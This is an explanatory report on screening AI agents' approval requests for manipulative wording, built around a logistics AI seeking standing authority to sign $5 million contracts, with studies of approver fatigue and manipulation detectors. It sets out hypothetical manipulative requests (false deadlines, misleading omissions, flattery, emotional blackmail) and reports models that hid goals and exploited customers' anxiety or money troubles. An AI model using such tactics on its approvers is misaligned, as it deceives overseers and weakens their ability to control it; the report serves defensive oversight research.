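# Automated screening of AI messages to approvers for manipulative content

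## How an AI asks for approval, and where screening fits

Automated screening of approval requests uses software to check the messages in which an AI system asks people for permission, and to flag content that might sway them by something other than good reasons. It is one part of the human oversight of AI agents. An agent is an AI system, usually a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, for example to query a database, send an email or make a payment. Some steps can cause irreversible harm, so the people who deploy agents put an approval gate before those steps. The agent proposes an action, and the software lets it go ahead only if a person approves.

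In this report, the sender is the AI that asks for approval, and the approver is a person whose consent it needs before it may act or gain authority. An approval request is everything the sender gives an approver in support of one decision, including the proposed action, the reasons for it and any later replies to questions. A screener is an automated system that reads the request before the approver does, or at the same time, and flags manipulative content. Manipulation here means, roughly, influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning.

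### The approval gate

Requiring approval for every action would make an agent useless, so organisations have to choose which actions need it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends human approval for high-stakes actions such as editing sensitive data, for irreversible ones such as payments and deletions, and for unusual behaviour, such as picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits, such as on purchases above a certain amount. The big platforms have similar arrangements. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent needs confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, needs active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also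 hand control back to a person, who changes the details of the action before it runs.

Some decisions need approval from more than one person. The usual reference is *dual authorization*, a definition from NIST, the US standards agency. It describes a system that requires at least two authorized people to be present and to act, each able to spot incorrect or unauthorized steps, in order to limit what a single insider can do. NIST's security control on the subject, which myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* reproduces, adds that approvers might collude, which is a reason to rotate the duty, and that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous in an emergency. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organisation may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions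 for policing and border control.

People skip the second approval when they are in a hurry. According to Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*, Amazon employees told the Financial Times that AI coding tools were involved in at least two outages at the company. They said that both times the engineers had not asked for a second person's approval, which protocol normally required. Amazon disputes much of this. It blamed a misconfigured access role, denied that there was a second event at its cloud business, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

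The example from here on is a company that has an AI run its logistics. The AI books freight, reorders stock and bargains with carriers, but people sign the contracts. It now asks two approvers, the head of operations and the finance director, for standing authority to sign contracts of up to $5 million each without review. This is a modest step beyond current practice. MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* describes how Walmart uses AI to negotiate replenishment terms for cheap, frequently purchased goods without human approval. The request is serious because the authority would be standing, so a mistaken approval would remove human review from every later contract under the limit instead of putting just one contract at risk. Ten contracts at the limit would total $50 million.

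### Why the AI's own message is a weak point

The head of operations could pull the carrier data herself and judge whether the AI should have this authority, but she probably won't, because the company bought the AI to save her that kind of work. She and the finance director will decide largely on what the AI has written to them. That weakens the case for having two approvers. NIST's definition assumes that each approver can spot a wrong step, but if both rely on the same few paragraphs from the AI, an omission that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

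Good design practice makes this dependence stronger. IMDA advises that requests be short and clear, state the risk, and not make approvers dig through long logs. This is sensible, since hardly anyone reads long logs, but it means that the agent requesting approval often writes the summary. One of the framework's case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent used by engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it also gives the user a plain-language explanation, for instance that it is about to back up the database, compress the copy and save it in a certain folder, leaving the original unchanged. A user who cannot read the command has to rely on that explanation, and if it leaves out a side effect, the user approves the side effect without knowing about it.

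Some experimental evidence suggests that explanations do more to increase agreement with an AI than to improve judgment. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. People who got explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The effect on reliance was small, and the model had no goal that depended on people agreeing, so the study shows a mild version of the problem.

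*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks from a software-security project, says that confident, polished explanations have already misled operators into approving harmful actions. It names an incident for six of its ten risks, but not for this one. The Singapore Consensus also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed for the approval step, which would either wear reviewers down with requests or show them summaries that look harmless. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, July 2025), a risk analysis, proposes monitoring the messages a developer's models send its employees and flagging attempts at manipulation.

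### The path of one request

With a screener in place, the logistics request goes through five steps.

1. The sender writes the request. It names the authority it wants and gives reasons: that contracts waited nine days for a signature last quarter, say, and that two carriers withdrew their offers in the meantime.
2. The screener reads the text and returns a score or a verdict. The company has settled in advance what a flag leads to, which might be a warning next to the message or a delay while someone looks into it.
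3. The two approvers read the request, along with whatever the screener returned, and may write back with questions. The AI's answers are part of the same request, so the screener has to read those as well. If it checks only the opening message, the sender can save its pressure for the replies.
4. The approvers decide. They have more choices than yes and no. IMDA suggests letting people edit a complex plan before they approve it, and asking for a written justification when the risk is high. The finance director might offer a limit of $500,000 for six months. The authority takes effect only if both agree, and if one of them is unreachable the system should refuse by default, which is again IMDA's advice.
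5. The log stores the request, the screener's output, the decision and the time each approver took. IMDA recommends tracking how often people overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, because a very low override rate or very short response times can be signs of rubber-stamping. The log also lets someone go back later and count what the screener let through.

Either a trained classifier or an AI judge can do the screening at step 2. A trained classifier is a model that developers fit to examples people have labelled manipulative or acceptable, and it gives each new message a score. An AI judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions about what to look for, and it can return reasons along with its verdict. Testers run persuasion evaluations before deployment, not on live requests, to measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics or how far its messages change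 what people believe or do. The company can use the results to decide how wary to be of the model sending the requests.

A screener's miss rate, which engineers usually call the false-negative rate, is the share of manipulative messages it lets through. Its false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable messages it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a screener that flags everything has a miss rate of zero.

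Lowering either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate tends to raise the other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a related tool, a classifier that blocks dangerous commands by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, without seeing the agent's prose. The classifier's fast first stage, which Anthropic told to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of 52 real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a second stage that reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

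If the logistics company's screen misses a manipulative message, both approvers must judge it without a warning, and they may trust it more because it passed. A false alarm makes an honest case look suspicious. If there are enough false alarms, approvers will probably stop paying attention to flags.

### How closely approvers read

Screening would not be worth doing if approvers reliably caught bad requests themselves. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) has the most data on whether they do. It reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. That figure alone proves little, because most prompts are for safe, routine commands, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans the same agent presents. Many also reduce the number of prompts they see, with 62% having either switched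 permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), a miss rate of about 86%. The automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%), a miss rate of about 11%.

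The testers caught few of the commands that the software missed. The software blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the software allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the software alone. The testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the software, well below their average, so the commands that were hard for the software to catch seem to have been hard for people too.

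Testers also got worse over a session, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. People in the field call this decline approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study, concludes that a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day may be safer than one that sends five hundred, because by the three-hundredth harmless request the reviewer is clicking out of habit.

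These are the company's own data, from a post announcing that the automated check would become the default. The post gives no false alarm rate for the experiment. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user.

People did better in a smaller study. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) took 113 people with no software background through a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 everyday actions, 7 of them outside what the user had asked for. Participants who ruled on every action approved 96 of 238 such oversteps (40%) and stopped the other 60%, slightly more than the automated reviewer in the same experiment, which stopped about 54% by Yan's figures. Part of the gap between this study and Anthropic's may be due to how often bad requests appeared. More than a third of Yan's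 prompts should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a single bad one in a long run of harmless ones. Yan's oversteps were also milder than Anthropic's dangerous commands, and some participants may have wanted them.

Both experiments tested whether people notice a bad action, not whether a well-written message can persuade them to approve one. The logistics request also differs from a shell command because it comes once and involves a large sum. It looks more like the plans that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the time. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports interviews in which people said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some said they approved actions without really thinking about the content. A $5 million limit should get both approvers to read closely, but that exposes them to everything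 the AI has written, so for approvers like these the wording needs checking as well as the action.

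## What makes a request manipulative

Every approval request is an attempt to influence someone, which is fine, because a request that gave approvers no reason to agree would waste their time. A screener therefore has to distinguish influence that approvers should welcome from influence they need protection against. Philosophers have argued for decades about how to draw this distinction and still disagree. Their disagreements are useful here because the messages they disagree about are also the ones a screener is likely to get wrong.

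### Persuasion and its neighbours

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how an AI model influences people, defines persuasion broadly as any influence meant to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion, the benign kind, uses facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and the persuader is open about the goal. It therefore succeeds only if the case holds up under the other person's scrutiny.

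Honest advocacy is close to this but can be one-sided. The advocate argues for one option with true statements and relevant reasons, and leaves the case against it to someone else. If the logistics AI truthfully writes that contracts waited nine days for a signature last quarter, that is honest advocacy, even though the whole message is an attempt to get approval.

Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, and it doesn't have to involve a lie. Deception is the special case in which the sender tries to make someone believe something the sender thinks is false. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, as do Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*.

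Coercion takes away a person's acceptable options without interfering with her reasoning. If the AI threatened to halt all shipments until someone signed, the head of operations might reason clearly and still approve, because every alternative had become unacceptable. Nudging changes how a choice is laid out without removing any option. For example, the AI might attach a form with "approve" already ticked, or list the $5 million limit above the smaller ones. Philosophers dispute whether nudges are manipulative.

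### What philosophers think manipulation is

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers the main accounts of manipulation and the objections to each, including objections to the account Noggle himself defends.

The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is too narrow. Taken literally, it covers hypnosis, subliminal advertising as people imagine it, and hardly anything else. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulative would include far too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for an interview. Some philosophers therefore claim instead that manipulation makes a person's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo, for instance, holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her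 reasons for acting. The working definition above is of this kind and has the same main problem, which is that there are several kinds of reason. A finance director has reasons of prudence, morality and loyalty to the firm, and someone has to decide which of them a request must not interfere with.

On the trickery account, which Noggle put forward in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if the person dwells on something that matters less to the choice. The account covers many cases, but much of what people call manipulation involves no trick, such as a colleague nagging you until you sign.

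Defenders of the trickery account also disagree about whose standards count. In Noggle's version, the manipulator's own standards count, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it influencer-centred. If the logistics AI misreads an email and reports, in good faith, a deadline that does not exist, it has manipulated nobody on Noggle's version. It may have manipulated someone if the test is instead whether the belief it causes is false.

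The pressure account starts from cases like nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced and could still say no, but agrees because refusing would be awkward. This kind of pressure is somewhere between persuasion and coercion. The account doesn't cover all manipulation, because some is pure misdirection and puts no pressure on anybody. Most of the philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it explains some cases.

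Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), and in a book five years later, that trickery and pressure both count as manipulation because both are attempts to get someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets a person to act against her own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. It is doubtful that pressure always works this way. A patient whose doctor pressures him to take a pill might sensibly decide to take it to stay on good terms with the doctor.

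In another recent book, Shlomo Cohen gives up on a strict definition. He thinks influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many of a set of features they have, such as exploiting a weakness or being hard to see through, and that there is no clear boundary. The debate continues in two special issues on manipulation, which De Marco and Davies announce in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*. Noggle and Cohen answer each other in one, and four other authors comment in the other, due in March 2027.

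Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This explains why misleading omissions are so troubling, since people can't resist an influence they don't know about. But the definition seems to leave out guilt trips and peer pressure, which happen in the open, as does a teenager's nagging for a new phone. Defenders can reply that someone who recognizes a guilt trip and gives in anyway has acted on a bad reason rather than been manipulated. That reply is consistent, but the distinction hardly matters to the logistics company, which would want to know about the guilt trip either way.

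AI researchers often use a version of the hidden-influence account. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), which describes an interface that warns people about manipulative chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition fits a chatbot that poses as a neutral adviser. It fits approval requests less well, because the AI's immediate objective is what it is asking for. Even a blatant guilt trip would count as manipulation only if the AI had some further aim behind the request.

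### Adapting the idea to AI

Most of these accounts assume that the manipulator has a mind, so it is unclear how far they apply to software. Carroll and colleagues list four features that a definition could draw on and find problems with each, but they do not offer a definition themselves.

- *Incentives.* An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so would have increased its reward in training. But it may never act on the incentive, and in principle it could stumble into manipulation without one.
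- *Intent.* An AI has intent, in their sense, if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness. Nobody agrees on how to measure it, yet without it a system that misleads someone once, by accident, counts as a manipulator.
- *Covertness.* This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the AI is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, but they cannot say how much ignorance is enough. Few people know how the AI they use was trained.
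- *Harm.* Deciding which changes in a person's beliefs or behaviour are harmful takes a value judgment, and people will disagree about it.

A more basic problem for a screener is that none of the four is in the text of a message. Incentives come from training, intent lies in the model's processing, covertness depends on what the approver knows, and harm depends on what happens later. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies the first three to the EU's legal terms and accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

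Harm is an especially difficult test for a screener to apply, because it must judge a request before the approver has made a decision. The AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. Akbulut and colleagues call this outcome harm and distinguish it from process harm, the wrong done to a person by undermining her ability to deliberate. Process harm occurs even if the attempt fails or the person makes a good decision. So a request can deserve a flag even if the logistics AI ought to have the authority.

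The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several ways to deal with the requirement that manipulation be intentional when the manipulator is an AI. One could drop the requirement, keep it and conclude that AI never manipulates, or say that AI manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk's suggestion seems to fit best. He thinks manipulators are careless, in that they influence people without regard to whether their method shows those people any reasons. A model whose training rewarded it for getting approvals might use whatever wording gets them, true or false, without any plan to mislead, and on Klenk's view that would still be manipulation.

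### Seven versions of one request

The accounts differ when applied to particular messages. In the plainest version of the logistics request, the AI writes that the carriers' yearly bidding opens on Monday, that offers lapse after 24 hours, and that it will miss them without standing authority. All of this is true, and the message is not manipulative under any of the accounts. The approvers may feel hurried, but the carriers set the deadline and the AI has only reported it. The deadline must also be relevant to the decision, however. If one offer expired on Friday, that would be a reason to sign one contract by Friday. Using it to get standing authority would misdirect the approvers' attention, which is a fault under the trickery account even when every word is true.

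Now suppose that offers stay open for a month and the AI knows it. The same message is now deceptive. It is manipulative on the trickery account because it causes a false belief, and on the hidden-influence account because the approvers cannot tell how it is influencing them. It is also manipulative on the view that manipulation makes deliberation worse. It is not manipulative on a literal reading of "bypassing reason", since the approvers reason properly from a false premise. The pressure account does little to distinguish this case from the one with a real deadline, because the approvers feel the same pressure in both. Of Carroll and colleagues' features, intent and covertness are clearly present, and harm depends on what the AI does with the authority.

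In another version, everything the AI says is true. It reports that contracts waited nine days and that two carriers withdrew, but not that the company's lawyers found serious mistakes in three contracts it had drafted. The lawyers found them in the pre-signature checks that the approvers would be giving up. Carroll and colleagues give a good example of this kind of manipulation, in which you keep someone off a plane by telling him about recent crashes, all of them real. If the AI left out the mistakes so that the authority would look safe, the message is manipulative on the trickery and hidden-influence accounts, and it plainly makes deliberation worse. It isn't manipulative on the pressure account. But every summary leaves things out, and under the Singapore framework they should be short. If the AI had no idea that the mistakes mattered, only accounts that don't require intent, such as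 Klenk's, could still count the omission as manipulation.

Flattery is harder to classify. The AI might tell the finance director, in a separate note, that nobody in the company understands risk as he does, and that he will see at once why the limit is sensible. This is a non-rational influence, so it is manipulative under the loose version of the bypassing-reason account. It is a trick only if it gives him an inflated view of his own judgment or makes him trust the AI more than he should. It does not meet the pressure account's definition, because it attaches no obvious penalty to refusing. It is hidden, or covert in Carroll and colleagues' scheme, only if he fails to notice it. Smith and colleagues' interface flags flattery, but Akbulut and colleagues did not include it among the eight tactics they counted.

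An appeal to fear can be fair. One of the company's customers is a hospital chain, and the AI describes in some detail how a late signature delayed a delivery of insulin and how that affected patients. The story is true, and faster signing would prevent a repeat. The approvers ought to be worried by this, so the AI is not tricking them, and it hides nothing and threatens nobody. According to Carroll and colleagues, an approver who understands the purpose of the description and accepts it has been persuaded. The appeal counts as manipulative only under the loose version of the view that manipulation bypasses reason, and philosophers treat such cases as an objection to that version.

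A request can also present the same facts as losses. "Refusing will cost the company $400,000 a year" and "approving will save the company $400,000 a year" describe the same difference, but people may react to them differently. Some evidence suggests, for example, that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate. Framing is a standard example of hidden influence. It bypasses reason in the sense that it works outside conscious thought, but it involves no pressure. It is a trick if the loss frame leads the approver to give the figure more attention than it deserves.

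Defenders of nudging point out that any figure has to be framed somehow. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway car who can't avoid bumping into people and uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the closing doors. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the shove. This seems right, and it means that a loss frame is worse if the AI chose it for its effect. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the case depends on intent.

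Finally, the AI writes that a refusal would hurt it deeply after all the work it has done. This is emotional blackmail, a central example for the pressure account, because it makes refusing feel worse. It is also a trick if the AI has no feelings to hurt, or if the guilt it provokes in the approver is out of proportion. The plea is not hidden, so emotional blackmail is the standard counterexample to the hidden-influence account. It also fits awkwardly into Carroll and colleagues' scheme, in which a person who is aware of an influence has been persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she does not. An approver who gives in to the plea against her better judgment has not really assented, but the AI has not taken away her other options either.

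### What text, facts and aims can each reveal

The accounts disagree about several of these messages, and the evidence a screener needs is often outside the message.

| Version of the request | What the wording shows | What needs checking against the facts | What depends on the sender's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| True deadline | Urgency | Whether the deadline exists and bears on this decision | Very little |
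| False deadline | The same urgency | Whether the deadline exists | Whether it is a lie or a mistake |
| Main risk left out | Nothing unusual | What is missing and how much it matters | Whether the omission was meant to mislead |
| Flattery | The praise | Whether the praise is deserved | Whether it is there to win him over |
| Warranted fear | An appeal to fear | Whether the harm is real and approval would prevent it | Very little |
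| Loss framing | The frame | Whether the figure is right | Whether the AI chose the frame for its effect |
| Plea about being hurt | The plea and the guilt it invites | Whether the AI can be hurt, which nobody can settle at present | Whether it is a tactic |

A screener that reads only the message can't tell the true deadline from the false one because the words are identical, so it must flag both or neither. It also can't detect that the message omits the lawyers' findings unless it knows about them. With access to company records, it could check some of this, but that is a different job from reading for tone.

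Researchers call features of wording such as guilt appeals "manipulative cues." Akbulut and colleagues counted eight: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making someone doubt her surroundings, making her doubt her own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Identifying at least two of these depends partly on facts outside the message, since nobody can tell from a sentence alone that its promise or urgency is false. Appeals to fear are easy to spot, but a screener that flags all of them will also flag the insulin story.

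Some manipulation is visible in the wording. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service assistants that a business had secretly told to promote one option. They count a reply as exploitative if at least one sentence uses something the customer has disclosed, such as anxiety or lack of money, as a reason or as pressure to take that option, decide now or stop asking other people. Sympathy alone doesn't count, and neither does arguing from the merits. In their example, a customer who is short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and the assistant recommends the voucher because money is tight, which anyone reading the exchange can see is a terrible reason.

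Detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained on such replies identified exploitative pushes with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, though their human annotators agreed less about whether a reply was exploitative than about whether it was pushing. The same rule would work on the later replies in an approval request. If the finance director mentions that he is worn out from closing the quarter, and the AI answers that this is all the more reason to approve now and stop worrying about it, the text of the reply shows that the AI is exploiting his tiredness.

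The AI's aims are the hardest thing to determine, but the right response depends on them. If a request cites the wrong deadline because the AI misread an email, someone can correct the deadline and reconsider the request. But an AI that invented the deadline should not get standing authority over anything.

Jiang and colleagues knew when a hidden goal was behind a reply because they had put it there. They first asked each model for its recommendation 20 times without any goal, then told it to promote the other option and watched its replies shift. Someone who sees a single conversation can't make this comparison. When the business had told the assistant to hide its goal, a detector trained only on assistants with openly stated goals scored 53% AUROC at distinguishing replies that pushed an option because of a goal from replies that pushed one without a goal. AUROC is the chance that a detector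 scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 50%. Training on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%, which suggests that hidden goals leave traces in the wording. But the researchers could label their examples because they had written the goals themselves. If the logistics AI had picked up an aim of its own during training, nobody would have labelled examples of it.

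Unlike an outsider, the company can run tests. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking whether a system changes its behaviour to keep its influence over a person when circumstances change. The company could tell a copy of the AI that offers stay open for a month and see whether the urgent deadline still appears in its request. It could also tell the copy that the finance director doesn't care about savings. If the copy then replaces the savings in its request with praise for his judgment, that is some evidence that the AI is choosing its reasons by what will work on him.

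## How classifiers and AI judges detect manipulative wording

The logistics company doesn't have time to run experiments on a copy of the AI for every request, so it also needs a screener that can assess a message within seconds. Researchers have built many detectors that could do this, mostly for chatbots that talk to customers, and they build them in much the same way whatever the setting.

### Cues, examples and labels

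A builder first decides what the detector should look for. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of simulated conversations with chatbots, takes seven tactics from Noggle's encyclopedia entry and defines each in one sentence. Guilt-tripping, for instance, means making someone feel guilty for not wanting to comply, and reciprocity pressure means doing someone a small favour first so that they feel they owe one in return. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 strategies, some of which are hardly features of wording, such as posing as neutral while steering towards a fixed conclusion. Jiang and colleagues look only for the use of a customer's disclosures as leverage. A narrow definition like theirs makes every later step easier, but the detector will miss whatever falls outside it.

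The builder then needs examples, and since nobody has a large stock of manipulative approval requests, they have to come from elsewhere. *MentalManip* (2024) uses film dialogue, *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses transcripts of reality shows, and *CLAIM* (2025) uses courtroom exchanges. Contro and colleagues had three language models write both sides of conversations between a chatbot and a user, with instructions to use a particular tactic, to be persuasive, or simply to help. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) is unusual in studying real products. It found emotional manipulation in 37.4% of companion apps' replies to users who said goodbye. The harmless examples matter as much as the manipulative ones. A detector trained only on easy contrasts, such as guilt trips and delivery schedules, will be unreliable on honest requests that happen to be urgent.

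People, or sometimes other language models, then label each message. To check the labels, the builder has at least two of them label the same messages and measures their agreement, usually with kappa or alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement depends heavily on how concrete the question is. The raters in the companion-app study looked for a few narrow tactics, such as telling users they are leaving too soon, and their agreement was between 0.91 and 1 on every app. Agreement among Contro and colleagues' annotators was 0.61 on whether a chatbot was being manipulative at all, but only 0.23 on guilt-tripping and 0.17 on "negging", making people feel bad about themselves in a way that complying would relieve.

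Those low scores somewhat understate how much people agreed, because alpha drops when almost all the examples are in one category. An alternative statistic that allows for this gives 0.80 for manipulation in general and 0.50 for negging, but only 0.24 for gaslighting, which Contro and colleagues define as making someone doubt their own judgment and rely more on the manipulator's advice. A detector can't learn to recognize gaslighting from people's labels if they can't agree on which messages contain it.

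Builders of detectors often drop the messages their labellers disagree on. Jiang and colleagues, for example, trained and tested their detectors only on replies that both labellers had marked the same way. This gives cleaner labels but removes borderline messages, so the test scores probably overstate how well a detector would do on all incoming messages.

### Training or instructing a model

The simplest detectors are word-frequency models. They count the words and word pairs in a message, give extra weight to those that are rare in other messages, and learn which ones tend to appear in messages labeled "manipulative". These models take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they capture almost nothing about how the words fit together.

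Vocabulary gives some indication that a message is manipulative. In *Resistance Against Manipulative AI*, Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek (2024) had five language models write truthful and misleading hints for quiz questions, and found that the misleading ones were more emotional and less analytical. The sample was small, with 44 usable misleading hints. When a psychologist sorted the hints by how they persuaded, 82.5% relied on logical argument, including all of GPT-4's, and 17.5% relied on emotion. A screener that looks mainly for emotional language would find little to flag in hints that rely on logic.

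A fine-tuned encoder is a small language model, such as RoBERTa or DeBERTa, that turns a message into numbers reflecting what each word means in its context. The builder takes a model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it further on the labelled messages. The encoder can run on the company's own machines, so confidential requests don't have to go to an outside provider. Its main drawback is that it needs many labelled examples.

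An AI judge needs few or no labelled examples. The judge in *CLAIM* gets a dialogue and three instructions: say whether there is any manipulation, name the main manipulator, and pick the techniques from a fixed list. Another version of the prompt adds five worked examples, three manipulative and two not. In *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, Ma, Na and colleagues (2024) have the model first summarise what each speaker is trying to achieve, then use the summaries to reach a verdict. In tests on film dialogues, this method missed fewer cases of manipulation than other ways of prompting.

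Giving the judge more context also helps. Wilczyński and colleagues showed judges either a hint alone or a hint with the prompt that had produced it. With the prompt, every judge caught more misleading hints and GPT-4 caught all of them, but about a third of the hints GPT-4 flagged were not misleading by the annotators' criteria.

A trained detector returns a score for each message, and the builder sets the threshold at which a message is flagged. The builder can instead ask an AI judge for a yes or a no, but the model then applies a threshold of its own, which nobody knows in advance.

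Two studies that used GPT-4o as a judge found opposite patterns of error. In *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024), it gave yes-or-no verdicts on film dialogues and caught 95% of the manipulative ones. However, its overall accuracy was 74%, and the published figures imply that it also flagged about 72% of the harmless dialogues. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) simulated advice on eight kinds of decision, from what to have for lunch to whether to report misconduct at work. A fifth of the assistants were told to lead the user to a bad choice. The judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, used Ma and colleagues' method. They flagged only 0.2% of the benign assistants but missed 73% of the malicious ones.

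Pi and colleagues then had the judge give a score from 0 to 10 and set the threshold at 2, which cut the misses to 20%. The false alarm rate rose to about 2% overall and to 7% for the dilemma about misconduct. They report that 2 worked best but don't describe testing it on separate conversations, so it might do worse on new ones. They also based their labels on the assistants' instructions rather than the text, so some of the misses may be replies with nothing wrong in them. Still, a judge that is strict with film scripts may not be strict with memos, so a company has to set the threshold on messages like its own.

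### Replies that exploit what a customer has disclosed

Jiang and colleagues' study of customer-service assistants (November 2026) is far larger than the others, and easier to interpret because the researchers controlled each assistant's goal. They wrote 540 everyday decisions, each with two options, in 12 domains including health, finance, employment and legal advice, and collected 619,600 replies from 15 models.

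Each customer message disclosed one thing about the customer and had a second version that disclosed the opposite. In one pair, "I feel very anxious about this and cannot think straight" became "I feel calm about this and can take my time." The other three pairs were about having little money, not understanding the subject, and having nobody to talk it through with. Because only one sentence changes between versions, any difference in the replies shows whether the assistant is targeting the vulnerability.

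The instructions varied too. In the plainest version, the business told the assistant to get the customer to choose a given option. In others, it told the assistant to hide this goal and write like a neutral adviser, said that management and the legal team had approved the goal, or offered 100 points for success and asked the assistant to think about what the customer believes, wants and fears.

Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option they had been told to promote. The nine open-source models steered customers towards it in 13.9% of replies when they had no goal, 54.1% with a plain instruction to promote it and 69.3% when they could win points. Twelve of the 15 exploited the customer's distress or money troubles to do so. With the plain instruction, the goal raised the open-source models' rate of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and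 by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. They pushed slightly less with customers who admitted they didn't understand the subject. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the option in at most 2.1% of replies, so a developer can evidently train a model not to do this.

Two language models labelled all the replies, and two people labelled 300 of them as a check. The two people's agreement was 0.90 on whether a reply was pushing an option and 0.69 on whether it was exploiting the disclosure. The models' scores were 0.85 and 0.60, so exploitation was harder for both to judge. On the replies where both people agreed, the models' shared label matched theirs 96% of the time.

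Jiang and colleagues trained detectors for three tasks, using only replies that the open-source models wrote under the plain instruction. They then tested the detectors on new scenarios, on the other styles of instruction, and on replies from six closed models from OpenAI and Google. The table gives the AUROC ranges, where guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Word-frequency models | Fine-tuned encoders | Untrained AI judges |
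|---|---|---|---|
| Find exploitative pushes among all replies | 83–86% | 94–97% | Not tested |
| Separate exploitative pushes from ordinary ones | 67–70% | 85–92% | 54–67% |
| Tell whether a business's goal lies behind a push | 84–87% | 86–90% | 71–78% with the plain instruction, 44–47% with a hidden goal |

Separating exploitative pushes from ordinary ones is the hardest task, because both kinds of reply are meant to sell something and word counts mostly detect the selling. Word-frequency models were about 63% accurate, where guessing would again give 50%. Fine-tuned encoders reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% when also given the customer's message. On an easier test that included only replies written under the plain instruction, small untrained judges scored 52% to 53%, and the two better ones, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 62%.

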